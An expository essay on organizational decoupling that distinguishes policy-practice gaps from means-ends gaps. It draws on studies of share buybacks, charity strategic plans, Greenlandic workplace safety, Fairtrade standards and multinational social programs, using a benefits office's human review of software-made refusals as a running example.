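# Policy-practice and means-ends decoupling, and which of them fits human review of automated decisions

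## The two gaps: between policy and practice, and between practice and result

In the study of organizations, decoupling means a lasting gap between a policy and what people do under it, or between what they do and what the policy is for. Sociologists first developed the idea in work on schools, and later researchers applied it to company boards, charities and environmental standards. It also applies to human review, a safeguard that now accompanies many automated decisions. In human review, a person examines a computer system's output and can change it before or after it takes effect.

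Suppose a benefits office uses software to sort applications, and has a rule that a caseworker must check every refusal before the letter goes out. In one month the software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. In one version of this office, the caseworkers have a queue to clear and press the confirm button without checking, so all 100 wrong letters go out. In another version, they read every file and compare it with the eligibility rules before signing. But the file contains the same records the software used, and the errors are in those records, such as an income that belongs to someone else with the same name, or a change of address that nobody entered. The caseworkers correctly find that each refusal follows from the file, so the same 100 wrong letters go out.

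Neither an applicant nor a manager who saw only the letters could tell the two versions apart, but they need different fixes. If nobody checks, the manager has to find time, staff or discipline, and does not yet know whether checking would help. More discipline would change nothing when all the caseworkers already check; they need a second source of records or a phone call to the applicant.

A safeguard's policy should lead to a practice, and the practice should lead to a result. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization formally adopts a policy but does not carry it out, or carries it out only for show. In means-ends decoupling, the organization carries out the policy as written, but the policy does not achieve its goal. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) call the first symbolic adoption and the second symbolic implementation. The second label can mislead because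 the organization may be sincere in carrying out the policy.

If nobody checks the refusals, the wrong letters are not evidence against human review, because no review took place. To tell the two failures apart, researchers therefore have to observe the checking as well as the letters.

### From ceremony to audit

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why modern organizations have so much formal structure (departments, job titles, programs, written procedures) when research kept finding that daily work did not follow it. The usual theory was that structure coordinates work. They argued that it also earns legitimacy. Law, the professions and public opinion treat certain arrangements as proper, and an organization that adopts them gains support and resources whether or not they improve its work. A company puts up No Smoking signs, enforced or not, because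 it would look negligent without them. It hires economists whose analyses reassure investors even if no one inside the firm reads or believes them.

General rules fit particular cases badly. A standard treatment, for example, may make little sense for a particular patient. If managers enforced every rule and measured every result, they would mostly produce a public record of how badly the rules fit. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations therefore separate their formal structure from the work. They delegate to professionals, keep goals vague, and turn inspection into a ceremony. People inside and outside the organization go along because they assume everyone is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, and they took no position on whether it does harm overall.

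Meyer and Rowan's article describes both gaps, though later writers mostly took from it the gap between policy and practice. Its list of ways in which structure and activity fail to match includes decisions that nobody implements and decisions that people do implement but that have uncertain consequences. Meyer and Rowan also wrote that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." A hospital can substitute an activity (treatment) for a result (cure) and then perform the activity faithfully. This is an example of what was named means-ends decoupling 35 years later.

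Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished the gap between policy and practice from the gap between means and ends, and argued that the second is now more prevalent and more consequential. They reason that as management science and expectations of accountability and transparency have spread, organizations have come under more pressure to do what their policies promise, in more and more areas, from protecting nature to raising employee morale. When a funder or regulator asks for proof that a policy is in operation, an empty policy becomes risky, so the organization carries it out. That proof doesn't show that the policy achieves its purpose, and in many of the newer areas nobody can trace the effect. Bromley and Powell reached this view by reviewing and criticizing earlier research, so "more prevalent" is a judgment about a trend, not a measured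 share of organizations.

Their condition for means-ends decoupling is opacity. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) describes an opaque field as one where observers have trouble seeing what people do, linking it to outcomes, and measuring those outcomes. Benefit refusals are quite opaque, because a wrong refusal looks exactly like a right one until somebody checks the applicant's actual circumstances. But opacity alone does not determine which gap to expect, because an organization can also hide its failure to follow a policy more easily when outsiders cannot see the work. If outsiders inspect the practice closely but cannot measure the result, means-ends decoupling is the more likely failure. Wijen also argues, in the case of sustainability standards, that closing one gap can widen the other.

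The conditions for policy-practice decoupling lie closer to the people who are supposed to act. Bromley and colleagues name a lack of will or capacity, and cite research on the worldwide spread of stock exchanges, which found decoupling more likely where the exchange had spread through coercion. That finding may also matter for reviews that an organization sets up only because a law demands them. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied firms that respond to outside demands locally, without coordination across the whole firm, and found two routes to the gap. Where the firm knows much more about its own conduct than its stakeholders do, managers decouple deliberately ("faking it"), depending on how they see their interests. Where stakeholders want incompatible things, the gap can emerge unplanned ("muddling through"), depending on how far managers agree in their reading of the situation. Either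 route could explain the caseworkers who press the confirm button. Their manager may have set a quota that rules out reading the files, or one department may have asked for careful checks while another asked for same-day letters.

Bromley and Powell name three consequences of means-ends decoupling, all of which arise from efforts to monitor and evaluate work whose effects are hard to see. First, internal structures grow more complex. Bromley and colleagues give the example of audits, which lead organizations to add audit committees, internal auditors and audit officers. Second, organizations are perpetually reforming, presumably because no result ever shows whether the last reform worked. Third, resources are often diverted from core goals. In the benefits office that reads every file, one can imagine a review unit with its own supervisors and quarterly figures, a new checklist each year,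 and experienced caseworkers who sign refusals all day when they could be talking to applicants. An office where nobody checks the files avoids most of these problems, which helps to explain why Bromley and Powell consider means-ends decoupling more consequential than policy-practice decoupling.

### Buybacks that companies announced and did not make

Share buybacks are a well-measured case of policy-practice decoupling in corporate finance. In a buyback, a company purchases its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders that managers might otherwise spend on acquisitions or perks. The board approves a written plan to buy a stated number of shares, and the company announces it to the press. The plan does not set when the purchases will happen or guarantee that they will. In the late 1980s, large investors were pressing American companies to show that managers answered to shareholders,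 and adopting a buyback plan was one way to do so.

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 share buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the five years before. In each year a plan was open, the company bought an average of 9 percent of the shares available for purchase under the plan that year.

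That figure is yearly, and plans ran for several years, so it overstates the gap over a plan's whole life. For the companies' earlier plans, each measured as a whole, the study's measure of non-purchase averages 0.57, meaning that somewhat more than half of the shares stayed unbought. Westphal and Zajac do not report how many companies bought nothing, but their earlier research gives a similar figure for long-term incentive plans, which companies adopted to tie the chief executive's pay to performance. In 54 percent of those plans, the company never granted any shares.

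They then asked which companies failed to carry out their plans. They built an index of the chief executive's power over the board from four facts: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, what portion of the board had joined after the chief executive, whether one person was both chief executive and chair, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back less stock. The difference is statistically detectable but small, about 0.4 percentage points of the available shares per year for each point on the index (roughly one standard deviation). Companies that shared directors with firms that had not carried out their own plans also tended not to carry out theirs. The estimated difference is about 2 percentage points a year between a company whose connected firms had bought everything they announced and one whose connected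 firms had bought nothing. Westphal and Zajac interpret this as learning, because directors see on other boards that an announcement can be enough. It often was enough, since their related work found that the stock market also rewarded buyback plans that companies did not carry out.

A company can have an honest reason not to carry out a plan, such as a lawsuit or a price war. Westphal and Zajac concede this but reply that such reasons should not correlate with the power of chief executives or with shared directors. Their argument works well for the pattern across hundreds of firms. It is much weaker for any single firm, where an unexecuted plan might be either a show or a response to changed circumstances.

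Researchers could find this gap by comparing the number of shares the board authorized with the number the company bought, without deciding whether buybacks are good for shareholders. Human review seldom leaves records that make the gap so easy to find. Every file has a signature in both versions of the benefits office, so the signatures don't distinguish one version from the other.

### Which ends, and whose

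Means-ends decoupling is harder to establish because someone must first define the end, and the literature contains two definitions. Bromley and colleagues define it as the organization's core goals. Their examples are recycling, employee diversity, charitable giving and political action committees, which a company may run well without any clear benefit to its main business. Wijen defines it as the goals that the policy's makers intended.

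The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same facts. A bank that recycles nearly all its paper has achieved what the designers of its recycling program wanted, so on Wijen's reading means and ends are in line. On the other reading they are decoupled, because recycling paper does little for the bank's core business. The conclusions are reversed for an insurer whose reviewers correct no wrong denials but whose review procedure satisfies the regulator and keeps costs down. The procedure serves the insurer's core business but does nothing for the people the regulator wanted to protect. The goal of the policy is the more sensible yardstick for a safeguard, because people demand safeguards for the protection they should provide, regardless of their effect on the organization's main business.

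Even then, policymakers' stated goal may not be their real one. *Decoupling* research usually assumes that they mean what they say, which *Do policymakers mean what they say?* disputes. A legislature might require human review mainly to calm the public. If the review did that but caught no errors, it would achieve the legislature's real goal without achieving the stated one.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, would reserve the word "decoupling" for the gap between policy and practice. They argue that an organization that adopts a policy for show has a legitimacy problem and faces sanctions once outsiders start to monitor it, whereas one whose methods do not work has a technical problem of costs and design, which an older body of theory already addresses. They also object that ends are not fixed, so means cannot be decoupled from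 them. People often discover their goals by looking at the means they already have, and when many parties share a policy, they keep renegotiating its purpose. A symbolic policy can also become substantive, because critics may hold managers to the commitments they made in public.

Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, answers that the gap between means and ends was in Meyer and Rowan from the start, and that a theory that can't address whether policies work would be of little use to the people who run them. He accepts that goals evolve and that empty policies sometimes gain substance. But in opaque fields, he argues, people interpret the same arrangement too differently, and have interests too far apart, for their views ever to converge fully. Wijen is right about the history, although the passage he quotes, about structures that people believe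 to be rational means, supports him less well than the line about hospitals. The point that ends change matters more than the dispute over the word, because it raises a real difficulty for human review.

Such a review can serve at least four ends. The first is fewer errors, which requires reviewers to correct more wrong decisions than they introduce. The second is less discrimination, but discrimination can increase while errors fall. Suppose the hundred wrong refusals are split evenly between native speakers and immigrants, and reviewers correct 40 of those given to native speakers and 10 of those given to immigrants. The errors have halved, but immigrants now bear four times as many of them as native speakers do. The third end is to give the person affected a hearing, a chance to explain the circumstances to someone who has to consider them, which a review can do even when the refusal stands.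 The fourth is to make a named official answerable for the decision, someone who can explain it and who bears the consequences if it was wrong.

In the office that reads every file, the review does not improve accuracy. It also gives applicants no hearing, since nobody speaks to them. It may do reasonably well on answerability, because a caseworker has read the file behind each refusal and can say why the refusal followed from it. In the office where nobody checks, the letter carries a name, but nobody there could explain the refusal. A caseworker who phoned every applicant would provide a hearing, but might add errors by giving way to the most persuasive applicants.

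Because a review can serve several ends, an office that learns its reviewers correct nothing can always reply that correction was never the purpose, and that the review exists so that somebody is accountable for the refusals. That may be true, and a reader can check it against what the office wrote when it adopted the rule, before anyone had counted the letters.

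## Strategic plans in 200 American charities: both gaps in one population

A strategic plan sets out an organization's goals for the next few years and how it intends to reach them. Businesses have long written such plans, and American charities began doing so later, often because a funder wanted to see a plan before giving money. A charity can write a plan and not use it (policy-practice decoupling), or follow it faithfully without serving its mission any better (means-ends decoupling). Bromley and colleagues looked for both in one random sample of charities, to provide some evidence for a distinction that had been mostly theoretical.

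The sample came from the tax records of 7,106 charities in the ten counties around San Francisco Bay. Of the 264 charities the researchers tried to contact, 35 refused and 29 were never reached, most of which had closed. The other 200 took part (a 76 percent response rate). Most were small. About half had annual budgets below $200,000, and *Managing Through Challenges* (Gammal, Simard and colleagues, 2005), the project's first report on the sample, gives a median staff of 2.4 full-time positions. Interviewers met each executive director, or the board president if the charity had no staff, usually for 90 to 150 minutes. According to *When Nonprofits Act Like Businesses, Transparency Improves* (Lee, 2017), the fieldwork began in 2002 and took three years, so it fell in the slump after the dot-com boom.

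Ninety-three of the 200 charities had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Funders probably had a large influence on this. Gammal and colleagues found strategic or business plans at 46 percent of the charities overall, but at more than 60 percent of those with government or foundation money.

### Sorting the plans by what directors said about them

Bromley and colleagues could classify 80 of the 93 plans. They first noted the directors' own descriptions of their plans, such as a doorstop, something nobody could find, or integral to the work. They then grouped these descriptions into broader categories, wrote a protocol with descriptions, keywords and examples, and used it to go through the interviews again.

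A plan counted as policy-practice decoupling if it did not change daily work. Twenty-four of the 80 charities had such a plan. The director of a youth center, who updated the plan about once a year largely alone, told the interviewer, "I think it's helpful because it's what other people want." Not all of these charities were planning just for appearances. The head of an infertility support group described long meetings full of decisions that the group abandoned once it realized it could not afford to hire anyone.

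Forty-nine charities had made planning a regular part of their work, and Bromley and colleagues classified all of them as cases of means-ends decoupling. A charity could count in both groups, and at least seven of the 80 belong to neither. One youth group always had a three-year plan in force. "It's a constant process, like painting the Golden Gate Bridge," its director said. This is good evidence that the group plans continuously, but it doesn't show whether the planning helps its work with young people.

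The classification rests on a more general argument. Directors did not know for certain whether planning helped them achieve their mission, and Bromley and colleagues hold that nobody can show it, because the technique is too weakly developed and charitable work too varied. But this argument applies to every plan that a charity carries out. The group of 49 could even include charities that achieved what they had planned, since the study has no separate group for plans that charities used successfully. So 49 is the number of charities that carried out their plans, and only an upper limit on the number whose plans did not help the mission.

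The same problem affects one of the study's theoretical conclusions, that policy-practice decoupling decreases and means-ends decoupling increases as an organization carries out a policy more thoroughly. This result is almost inevitable with these categories, because a plan that people start to use automatically moves from one group to the other. Bromley and colleagues do give an imaginary case of a real trade-off, in which a school spends so much time and money on planning that it has to close.

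The count of 24 unused plans is firmer, though it may be too low. The researchers could not classify another 13 plans because the charities' directors knew too little about them or would not say enough. A director who cannot describe the plan is probably not using it much. If all 13 were unused, the share of unused plans would rise from 30 to 40 percent.

### Reasons for planning, and the traits that went with each outcome

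Most directors had several reasons for planning. In 71 of the 80 charities, at least one was opportunistic, meaning that the plan would meet an immediate need, often for money. A dance company, for example, planned for the first time because it had won a federal arts grant. Twenty-three charities had an associational reason, tied to their mission and identity. The director of a soup kitchen used planning to ask whether the community still needed the kitchen. Only 12 had a managerial reason, meaning that their directors saw planning as a normal part of running an organization. The director of a music program for inner-city youth thought that each employee's work plan should follow from the strategic plan.

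To find out which charities ended up in which group, Bromley and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for samples that are too small for regression and too large for close study of each case. The researcher records which of several traits each case has, then checks which combinations go with an outcome. The method uses the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" to describe these associations, without implying a cause. A trait is necessary if nearly all the cases with the outcome have it (here, at least 85 percent), and a combination is sufficient if nearly all the cases with it have the outcome.

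The analysis used eight traits:

| Trait | Plan not used (24 charities) | Plan in regular use (49 charities) |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic reason | 88% | 90% |
| Associational reason | 33% | 24% |
| Managerial reason | 4% | 22% |
| People beyond the director and board took part | 67% | 90% |
| Planning at regular intervals | 38% | 69% |
| Director in post for two years or less | 50% | 31% |
| Affected by the economic downturn | 79% | 69% |
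| Older than the median charity | 46% | 47% |

An opportunistic reason for planning was equally common among used and unused plans, so pressure from funders does not predict whether a charity will use its plan. Two combinations stood out among the plans in regular use: a managerial reason in an older charity (eight cases), and a managerial reason in a charity that felt the downturn (seven cases). Two others stood out among the unused plans: a new director who planned without involving staff or others (five cases), and an older charity, affected by the downturn, that planned irregularly and without wider participation (four cases). The downturn appears in both groups because a shortage of money seems to have pushed charities with a managerial outlook to use their plans and left others unable to carry theirs out.

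These patterns rest on few charities. Some charities fit both combinations for their group, so the combinations account for only 10 of the 49 plans in use and 8 of the 24 unused ones. In the table of combinations for the plans in use, the 80 charities fill 37 of the 64 possible rows, and 18 of those rows hold a single charity. The tests for necessity are also weaker than they sound. Bromley and colleagues report that the absence of a managerial reason was necessary for a plan to go unused, but 85 percent of all the charities lacked a managerial reason, so almost any group of them would have come close to passing the test.

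A simple count is more persuasive. Of the 12 charities with a managerial reason, 11 used their plans, compared with 38 of the other 68. But the reason and the outcome come from the same interview, and a director whose plan has become routine may describe it as a management tool.

### Directors as witnesses

A director's report that nobody uses the plan is fairly reliable, since few would invent such an admission, and more reliable than a report that everyone uses it. Bromley and colleagues acknowledge an executive bias, because they interviewed only a few staff and no clients. They collected some of the plans but did not compare them systematically with what the charities did. The directors' accounts were also hard to classify. When two of the researchers coded a subsample separately, they agreed on how a charity had used its plan only 74 percent of the time, a figure that includes agreement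 by chance.

The answer could also depend on the year of the interview, since eight charities were moving between the two groups. The youth center whose director valued the plan because other people wanted it had gone through a long planning process a few years earlier, when a public funder demanded one. The plan had since fallen out of use, but a researcher who visited during that process would have put the center in the other group. Human review may well change in the same way if caseworkers check carefully when a rule is new and then gradually stop.

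The directors could say little about means-ends decoupling, and the study did not measure results. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) pooled 87 correlations between planning and performance from 31 studies of public and private organizations. The average correlation was about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was stronger when studies measured whether organizations achieved their goals, and weaker when they measured efficiency. A later analysis of 183 samples, summarized in TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023), also found that corporate planning is associated with better performance, and that the strength of the association depends on the organization's circumstances.

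These correlations make it unlikely that planning was useless in all 49 charities, but they do not show how much it helped. Well-run organizations may be more likely to plan. Most of the studies that George and colleagues pooled measured planning and performance with the same survey, and the correlation was markedly lower in studies that used more than one source. One of their two tests for publication bias also suggested that studies with positive results were overrepresented.

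They also found that planning involving many stakeholders had a weaker relationship with performance than formal planning did. Among the Bay Area charities, the plans that people used typically had wide participation. The two studies measured different things in different organizations, so the comparison is only suggestive, but involving staff may do more to get a plan used than to make it effective.

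### One safety policy at different levels of a company

The charities were mostly so small that the director could speak for the whole organization. In a large company, the people who adopt a policy may never see how others carry it out. *Lost in Translation* (Voxted, Kappel and Hasle, 2026) follows health and safety policy from the top to the bottom of four large Greenlandic companies, one each in production, construction, retail and transport. It draws on 88 interviews with 114 people, from chief executives to workers, in Nuuk and three other towns.

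An earlier survey in Greenland (Kappel, Hasle and colleagues, 2023) found that 74 percent of companies with more than nine employees wanted a better work environment than the law requires, but only 45 percent met the requirements for the compulsory risk assessment. The survey treated each company as a single unit, so it could not show where in the company the policy failed.

Voxted and colleagues found policy-practice decoupling at the top of the four companies. All the chief executives called safety a high priority, but none gave priority to chairing or joining the safety committee, which by law a responsible top manager must chair. They trusted lower managers to act and seldom checked whether they had. One said that safety starts with the individual worker. Another put a qualified manager in charge of the work environment but gave him so many other tasks that he had no reasonable time for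 it. Voxted and colleagues interpreted this as executives coping with competing demands, not as deliberate deception.

At the local level, Voxted and colleagues found what they call means-ends decoupling, and traced it to a lack of time and money, gaps in knowledge, activities without consequences, and production targets that took precedence over safety. They use the term more loosely than this reference does. They include policies that people carry out in a weakened form, and some of their examples are policies that people did not carry out at all, which is policy-practice decoupling. A manager under pressure to raise output said that the factory's safety group should have met four times a year but never did. Another described an elaborate safety organization, then told the interviewer that it never met. Voxted and colleagues also assumed from the start that policy-practice decoupling would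 occur mainly at the top and means-ends decoupling mainly at the workplace, so the neat division between levels is partly a product of how they set up the study.

Some of their local examples do fit the stricter definition. Greenlandic companies must assess workplace risks at least every three years, partly through a worker questionnaire. One safety representative confirmed that workers at his company filled it in and that it was monitored from Nuuk, but he could not name anything that had changed as a result. At another company, everyone considered the ventilation a problem, and a middle manager had hoped that bad ratings would bring money to fix it. But the question was worded wrongly in Greenlandic, so the workers misunderstood it and the assessment recorded no problem. Voxted and colleagues call this an error, which becomes decoupling only when a company accepts such confusion. If the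 company keeps using the faulty form, its workers will complete the required assessments but the hazard will still be missed.

The same safety policy therefore failed in both ways. Executives announced a priority and did not act on it, some sites never held the required meetings, and others completed an assessment that changed nothing. A few sites did well, including one that held safety meetings every two weeks. The label "policy-practice decoupling" would fit the head office and some factories of one of these companies, but not its other factories. It would also lead to the wrong remedy for the factory with the mistranslated question, because a stricter demand to complete the assessment would only produce more misleading answers.

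The two versions of the benefits office could likewise be two branches of one agency, a busy one where caseworkers confirm refusals without reading them and a quiet one where they have time to read every file. An inspector who visited only one branch would reach a conclusion that was true of that branch but not of the whole agency, so a diagnosis has to be tied to a specific level, and often to a particular office.

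## Fairtrade and other sustainability standards: when stricter compliance works against the goal

At the Greenlandic company with the mistranslated questionnaire, enforcing the assessment more strictly would have produced more completed forms without improving the ventilation. Wijen goes further and argues that, in some fields, the measures that get people to follow a policy also make the policy less likely to reach its goal. His argument concerns voluntary sustainability standards, which are rules about social and environmental conduct that companies agree to follow, usually in return for a label. Fairtrade, whose label appears on cocoa, coffee and bananas, is one of the best known.

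Hundreds of sustainability standards appeared within three decades. When Wijen wrote, fish certified by the Marine Stewardship Council made up 7 percent of the world market for sea fish, and fair-trade bananas had about half of the British banana market. Shoppers cannot tell from a banana how the grower treated the workers, so they have to rely on the label. Some studies had found that certified producers did clearly better, while others found no improvement or found that they did worse. Wijen offers a theoretical explanation for these mixed results but does not test it.

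### Why standard setters write rigid rules

Wijen traces the opacity of a field to three sources. The first is causal complexity. Poverty, for example, has many interacting causes, so a company trying to reduce it among its suppliers cannot easily tell which of its actions matter. The second is practice multiplicity. Producers in different places work in many different ways, and a newcomer looking for an example may copy the wrong one. The third is behavioral invisibility. Outsiders cannot see what producers do, especially on remote farms and at the far end of long supply chains.

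Of these, only invisibility allows companies to cheat. With complexity and multiplicity, people fail honestly because they overlook what a standard requires or do not know how to meet it. The companies and campaign groups that write the standards therefore have to deal with ignorance as well as bad faith, and Wijen describes how they do it.

Standard setters counter inattention by writing concrete rules that apply to everyone. A farm manager can't act on a phrase such as "promoting social equity," so Fairtrade's requirements for hired labor are specific, including no child labor, no forced labor and access to collective bargaining. To motivate companies and farmers, standard setters offer higher prices, access to selective buyers and a better reputation. But an attractive label also draws companies that want its benefits without the costs of compliance, so standard setters need inspections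 and the power to withdraw the label. The Fair Labor Association, for instance, sends auditors on unannounced visits to large, high-risk clothing and shoe factories. Standard setters address a lack of knowledge by teaching "best practices." The coffee standard UTZ Certified gives farmers technical advice, and Fairtrade accredits smallholders only if they have formed cooperatives, which should strengthen their bargaining position.

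Uniform rules make compliance easier to police. An inspector can check for child labour in the same way on every farm, but would need much longer to find out whether a family is escaping poverty. Standard setters who fear cheating therefore have good reason to prefer rules that can be checked on a short visit.

### The child labor ban and the cooperative requirement

Features that help inspectors can also defeat the purpose of the rules. A narrow rule may solve one problem and create another elsewhere, which Wijen calls a waterbed effect. A uniform rule cannot suit every soil, culture and income level. A producer may lose the label for using a local solution that works better.

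Wijen's main example is the ban on child labor in many standards. The ban is meant to protect children from exploitation, but it can make poor families poorer. He quotes a 2012 report by the Forum of African Investigative Reporters, in which many small farmers said that enforcing the ban risked reducing their income and with it their children's chances of going to school. He suggests that the ban may be workable only for families with middling incomes, who can do without their children's work.

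An imaginary case shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 farming families join a standard that bans child labor, with the goal of getting children into school. In 40 better-off families, the children work instead of going to school, although their parents could manage without their help. In the other 60, the children attend school and work afterward to pay the fees. Under lax enforcement, half of the better-off families obey the ban and send their children to school, while the poorer families ignore it, so 20 families comply and 80 have children in school. Under strict enforcement, all 100 comply. The 40 better-off families send their children to school, but the 60 poorer ones can no longer pay the fees and take theirs out, so the number of families with children in school falls from 80 to 40.

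The result depends on the mix of families. With 90 better-off families and 10 poor ones, the same strict enforcement would raise the number with children in school from 55 to 90. On these assumptions, strict enforcement reduces the number of families with children in school only if more than a third of the families are poor. The result also depends on the goal. A standard setter that only wanted to stop children working would count strict enforcement as a complete success in both cases.

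The cooperative requirement may fail in a similar way. Fairtrade's stated mission includes giving producers more control over their lives, and a cooperative looks like a democratic way to do that. But according to the investigative reporters, the requirement worsened exploitation by traditional cocoa bosses, presumably because powerful local people can dominate a cooperative as they dominate a village. Both examples rest mainly on a report by critics of Fairtrade, which contains farmers' opinions but no count of children who left school or farmers who lost income. The examples therefore show that the mechanism is plausible, but not how common it is.

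### A trade-off between remedies

In a footnote, Wijen writes that the inverse relation holds between *remedying* policy-practice decoupling and *remedying* means-ends decoupling. He rejects the reading that an organization with less of one kind of decoupling must have more of the other.

A standard can suffer from both policy-practice and means-ends decoupling if its rules suit few producers and most producers ignore them anyway. It can also be largely free of both. Wijen gives the example of athletics, a fairly transparent field where strict anti-doping tests need not get in the way of fair play. Evidence of one failure therefore neither rules out the other nor makes it more likely. The trade-off arises when somebody tries to fix one failure in a field where outsiders have trouble seeing both conduct and results.

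Wijen expects the argument to apply to other opaque fields, including public service. Suppose the manager of the benefits office discovers that caseworkers confirm refusals without reading them. She introduces a checklist of twelve fields, a minimum time for each file and a signature beside every field. An auditor can verify all of this, and the caseworkers start to read. But a caseworker who suspects that an address is out of date now has nowhere to record it and no time to phone the applicant. The manager has closed the gap between policy and practice but made the gap between means and ends harder to close. This trade-off arises because she chose requirements that were easy to audit, when she could have made the phone call compulsory instead.

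For most of the article, Wijen says that strict enforcement "may" undermine the goal, but in the conclusion he writes that adopting rules in a highly opaque field cannot fully achieve their goals under any conditions. His argument better supports the weaker claim, because a strict rule that happens to fit nearly every producer would sacrifice little, as in the imaginary case with only 10 poor families.

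He proposes three ways to reduce the trade-off. One is for standard setters to adopt what he calls a systemic mindset, mapping the causes around a problem and running simulations or scenarios before they set a rule. In a very poor region, they might then replace the ban on child labor with limits on children's hours and tasks, and require employers to provide schooling. Such a rule could be much better for the 60 poorer families, but inspectors would have to verify hours, which is harder than noticing whether children are at work. The mapping also requires some of the causal knowledge that is scarce in an opaque field.

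Standard setters can also encourage producers to internalize the goals by choosing applicants who share them, training members regularly and setting up clubs where farmers learn from one another. Committed members need fewer rules and can use their discretion well. Wijen concedes that members who join purely for gain will not come to share the goals. A standard that admits only committed producers also leaves out those whose conduct most needs to change.

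Finally, standard setters can combine a few universal principles with "niche institutions," variants of the standard for different settings. Small fisheries with little data in developing countries need different rules from the large, well-documented ones that the Marine Stewardship Council certified. Starbucks and Conservation International based a coffee standard on field experiments in producing countries, which revealed practices that worked locally. The number of variants has to stay limited, however, because Wijen notes that poor performers may propose unusual practices to escape the rules.

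### Do shifting goals dissolve the problem?

Haack and Schoeneborn say the problem of ineffective means belongs to an older theory, contingency theory, which explains an organization's performance by the fit between its internal arrangements and its surroundings. On that view, a ban that impoverishes poor families is simply a case of bad fit. Haack and Schoeneborn also consider contingency theory incompatible with the tradition they trace to Meyer and Rowan, because contingency theory treats goals as facts against which a researcher can measure results.

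Contingency theory can explain why a uniform ban works badly on the poorest farms, but it is less helpful in explaining why standard setters chose one and keep it. Wijen attributes this to outsiders' distrust of producers, since outsiders can check compliance with a uniform ban. His explanation is based on legitimacy, which is what Haack and Schoeneborn want institutional theory to study. In his reply, Wijen notes that they do not contest this central mechanism.

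Haack and Schoeneborn's stronger objection is that empty policies can gain substance, so Wijen's trade-off treats a process as static. When critics discover or suspect that a company has carried out its social policies badly, its managers often respond with what other researchers call aspirational talk, a public promise to close the gap. Haack and Schoeneborn conclude that empty adoption can eventually lead to effective rules. If so, a standard setter who cracks down early may cut short a process that would have closed both the policy-practice gap and the means-ends gap.

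Wijen doubts that views in an opaque field ever fully converge, and that doubt applies here too. Even after years of discussion, a company that joined a standard to gain market access still has a reason to avoid expensive pollution controls.

Critics can hold a chocolate company to a promise about its suppliers' farms only if they can find out what happens there. If they succeed, they will push the company to enforce the promised ban, including on the families it harms. This pressure closes the gap between policy and practice, but it helps the children only if the critics are also willing to reconsider the rule. Haack and Schoeneborn's argument therefore suggests that the trade-off is less permanent than Wijen's article implies, but gives no reason to expect it to disappear. Neither side gives figures for how often empty promises lead to effective practice.

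### Four multinationals: local learning and central consistency

Nestlé made serious efforts to implement a system, including local training, to detect and remedy child labor in its supply chain. Many years later, child labor on the cocoa farms had not fallen substantially. Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024) start from this example in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* and ask why some companies do better than others.

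The researchers compared four large multinationals under pseudonyms: two mining companies (SouthMining and NorthMining), a water utility (WaterCo) and a tobacco company (TobaCo). They conducted 81 interviews with managers and advisers and collected 70 reports, newspaper articles and web posts. They identified 13 social or environmental initiatives that a company had clearly carried out and whose results they could assess. They counted a goal as reached if both the managers and the intended beneficiaries thought so. In three cases only the managers were satisfied, and the researchers counted the goal as not reached.

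| Company | Goal judged reached | Goal judged not reached |
|---|---|---|
| SouthMining | HIV treatment; restoring biodiversity; community programs | Whistleblowing on mine safety |
| WaterCo | Community programs; water and sanitation partnerships | Water quality through sewage works |
| NorthMining | Services for local communities | Partnership with local authorities; gender guidelines |
| TobaCo | None | Ending child labor; environmental training for farmers; biodiversity partnership |

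SouthMining and WaterCo reached the goal in five of seven initiatives, and NorthMining and TobaCo in one of six. Athanasopoulou and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call experimental implementation. At SouthMining and WaterCo, local managers found out what was happening around their sites, changed their practices accordingly, and learned more from the changes. NorthMining and TobaCo followed a consistency-oriented approach, in which headquarters gathered information from across the company and used it to standardize practices. They seldom used what they learned to adapt a practice to a particular place.

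NorthMining's partnership with local authorities in a developing country is a severe example. The company expected its mine to benefit the surrounding communities, and a compliance audit would have found little wrong. "We obeyed all the laws, we paid all the taxes," the head of the legal department told the interviewer. But the authorities were corrupt, and most of the money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died.

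SouthMining offered HIV treatment after consulting the community. Within three years, about 86 percent of its HIV-positive employees had registered with the program and nearly half of those had begun therapy. The researchers changed published figures by up to 10 percent to protect the company's identity. These numbers measure uptake more than health, but treatment produces results much more directly than a tax payment that must pass through a local government.

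Athanasopoulou and colleagues also found that 12 of 45 interviewees at SouthMining and WaterCo volunteered that social responsibility raises profits. None of the 36 interviewees at the other two companies did, and managers there more often described it as protection against risk. The researchers argue that managers who take the profit for granted do not have to keep proving it and can focus on whether a program works.

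These findings support Wijen's claim that solutions have to fit local conditions, but the evidence is limited. If the 13 initiatives were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The goals also differed in difficulty, since ending child labor in tobacco farming is harder than running a community program. Some of the evidence on beneficiaries' views came from the managers. The researchers knew how each initiative had turned out when they looked for an explanation, and they thought of knowledge as a factor only after the interviews. Their explanation fits all 13 initiatives, including the exceptions, but for five of them they had data on only one of its two parts, local learning or local adaptation.

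The study includes only initiatives that the companies had carried out, so it cannot test the other half of the trade-off, which is whether SouthMining's freedom for local managers also allowed some of them to do nothing. Managers at all four companies named regulation most often as an outside influence, followed by society and then competitors, so differences in external pressure are less likely to explain the results. This similarity also means that the comparison provides little evidence about what happens when a standard setter tightens enforcement.

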